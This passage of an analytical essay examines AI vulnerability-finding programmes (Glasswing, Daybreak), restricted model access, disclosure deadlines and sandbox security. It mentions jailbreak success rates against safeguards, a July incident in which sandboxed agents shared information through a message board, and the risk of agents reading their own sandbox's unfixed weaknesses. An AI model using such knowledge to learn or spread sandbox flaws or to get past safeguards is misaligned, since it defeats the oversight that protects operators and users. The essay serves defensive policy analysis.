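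VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. It compares those 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws before triage. This comparison is unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 would be about 4% of the flaws reported.

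Many reports are also recent, since the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between the two counts. But inexperience with the volume no longer explains everything. Anthropic said in November that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without public disclosure. In May, it had said that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, which would leave out the slowest cases.

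Checking candidate vulnerabilities is also a bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October 8, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

To get around this, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, assessed 25 of the service's findings. He decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity. He therefore confirmed 24%, far below the 94.2% that outside firms confirmed in another group of findings, though the two groups went through different checks and curl is only one project.

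Repairs go much faster when an organisation owns the code. On the first day of its security sprint, OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues in its own systems. Anthropic says its Opus 4.7 model helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses. Anthropic attributes this speed mainly to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

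A sandbox operator has both kinds of flaw. It may be able to correct its own firewall rule within a week. But if an agent finds a flaw in the host's kernel, and the finding waits 60 days for review, the maintainers take 30 days to fix it, and the operator takes another 60 to finish restarting its hosts, the fix takes 150 days in total. GLM-5.3 took about that long to match Mythos Preview.

So far, attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws that Anthropic reported. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. This is encouraging, but the count excludes flaws that have no CVE yet, and victims do not notice every attack. Attackers are also building similar tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google found an exposed server holding an attacker's framework for researching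 flaws and turning them into exploits.

An organisation therefore seems to have a defender's window if it has access to frontier models, owns the faulty component and can update it quickly. The evidence suggests that a small operator that depends on other people's patches does not.

### Who can use the strongest models?

Anthropic and OpenAI try to preserve defenders' head start by limiting who can use their models for advanced security work. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, each of which had to meet security requirements. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly.

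Since August, businesses have also been able to get results from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through Claude Security. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that they cannot use the model directly. This makes it harder to ask for a working exploit. A dishonest customer could presumably still scan somebody else's open-source code and keep the findings.

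OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August. The higher tier comes with a more advanced model, according to Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, with stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of high-risk requests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra does not refuse.

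| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | Anyone | Models that refuse many advanced cyber requests |
| Claude Security | Anthropic's business customers | Results of code scans by Mythos 5 |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals whom Anthropic approves | Claude models with fewer cyber safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Defenders whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI models with more freedom for defensive work |
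| Daybreak Red | A smaller group of approved customers | Advanced or non-public models for authorised attack testing |
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations | Mythos Preview and its successor |

Public models are trained to refuse harmful requests. If a model doesn't refuse, classifiers, which are separate programs that examine requests and responses, can still block the answer. OpenAI also looks for abuse after the fact and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

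The classifiers and account checks are needed to stop harmful requests that the models fail to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working against Astra, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

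Access rules do little against a model inside a developer's own sandbox. For the July evaluation, OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and turned off the production classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Its later tests suggested that the production safeguards would have prevented the incident. Developers have to remove some safeguards to measure a dangerous ability, so they need their strongest sandboxes for these evaluations.

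### What the restrictions cost defenders

A request to reproduce a sandbox escape looks much the same from an operator as from an attacker, so safeguards block some legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks can slow or stop defensive security work, and it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It also says its monitors may mistakenly interrupt some tasks, including long agent runs. Searches for sandbox flaws often require such runs.

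Incident response suffers most from delay. Responders have to give a model the attacker's commands and code, the sort of material classifiers are meant to detect. Hugging Face's security team had already begun to contain the intrusion and reconstruct it with its own open-source models when OpenAI contacted the company in July. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. A company that applies for special access during an attack will probably get it too late, so sandbox operators should apply in advance or keep an open model ready.

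The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. The developers are responding mainly by giving more defenders access. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and plans to expand the Cyber Verification Program.

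Subsidies reduce the cost of a search, but they don't supply the engineers needed to check and deploy the fixes. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew that it is still unclear how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit, and that critical infrastructure is difficult to patch (*Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*).

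### Who can read an unfixed finding?

Whoever runs a large search for vulnerabilities has to keep the unfixed ones secret. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings on to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,000 or so are duplicates or flaws that others had already reported, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it has not had the capacity to report. Six outside firms take part in the reviews, so people outside Anthropic and the maintainers also know about unfixed flaws.

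Anthropic uses its ledger to try to be accountable without revealing the flaws. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can practically recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding later, but not that the finding was right. The ledger shows the severity after a maintainer has received the report, and the project's name only when the disclosure period ends.

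Sandboxed agents could also read about their own sandbox's weaknesses if the Defense Factory's shared SECURITY.md file is in a repository they can copy. One agent could then tell many others, as the July agents did through their message board. An operator should keep unfixed findings in a separate system that ordinary agents cannot reach, and log every read.

Vendors may also hold copies of the findings. For example, cloud scans with the Defense Factory plugin run on OpenAI's service. It is less clear whether findings can enter training data. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI told Daybreak customers they can continue to opt out of having its models trained on their usage. This implies that OpenAI may train on the data of customers who don't opt out. A model trained on records of a vulnerability search could learn where a sandbox is weak, and deleting the records later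 would not remove what it had learned. An operator should opt out, and a developer should keep its own red-team transcripts out of training at least until the fixes are on every host.

### How long should a flaw stay secret?

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline, which was commonly 90 days. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* shortened the deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. Anthropic argues that other models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days, but it gives no rate of rediscovery.

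Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, will also shorten its deadline, but more slowly, from 90 to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Unlike Anthropic, it applies the same deadline to flaws of every severity, arguing that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

Under Anthropic's full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. A flaw that attackers are already using has a seven-day deadline. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, the maintainer's rating usually applies. The runc flaw, which its maintainer rated medium, would have had a 45-day deadline under these rules.

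Whether a shorter deadline protects users depends on how many maintainers can meet it. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of rediscovering a given flaw each month, and maintainers always deliver their fix on the last permitted day. With a 90-day deadline, attackers learn of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the flaws before a fix exists. With a 30-day deadline they learn of 10% by themselves, plus every flaw that becomes public without a fix. If a share *s* of maintainers misses the shorter deadline, the total is:

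0.10 + 0.90 × *s*

This reaches 27% when *s* is 19%, so the shorter deadline is better only if fewer than about one in five maintainers miss it. If the monthly chance of rediscovery is 3%, that limit falls to about one in seventeen.

Glasswing's record suggests that far more than a fifth of flaws could remain unpatched after a 30-day deadline. Many would also miss a 90-day deadline, and for those the shorter deadline mainly makes the flaw public two months earlier. Once a flaw is public, a sandbox operator can at least disconnect the vulnerable service, even without a patch. Anthropic says it will send a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible, and agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings.

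In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up" under Project Zero's policy.

Anthropic will also wait 30 days instead of 45 after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update. This delay protects users less than it seems to, because attackers can find the vulnerability by studying the patch. Operators are safer assuming that attacks begin when a patch for their kernel or virtual machine monitor becomes public, rather than when the detailed report appears.

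### Wide access or restriction

Restriction is easiest to justify for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. With a hosted model, the company can still suspend an account or tighten a classifier. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term. According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), the group argued in its April memo that today's patching and response processes were not built for this volume of flaws.

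Supporters of wide access reply that the restrictions hold back honest defenders while attackers use whatever they can download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the July incident by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

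A quiet month is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it can't rule out a slower effect. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no records with the model's developer, so investigators may not know which model the attacker used. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Hugging Face's business depends on open ones.

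In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, is better than other models at finding flaws, and he criticizes the company for withholding the data. He is right that outsiders can't check most of the findings yet. But several results from outside Anthropic contradict his broader claim, at least for exploits. For example, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. If he were right, keeping the model private would neither hurt defenders much nor protect them much.

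The strongest evidence that these tools help defenders comes from cases where skilled people chose the target and checked the results. Two EU cybersecurity bodies used several frontier models to review 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. This supports giving capable teams access quickly and is compatible with limits on anonymous use.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently decide, for the most part, which teams qualify. They also sell the models and, in the case of their own sandboxes, run the systems at risk. Ji asks whether AI companies should set the terms of these partnerships, a role that public agencies have traditionally shared. An independent body could use published criteria to admit defenders, including small operators and competitors that a developer has little commercial reason to help.
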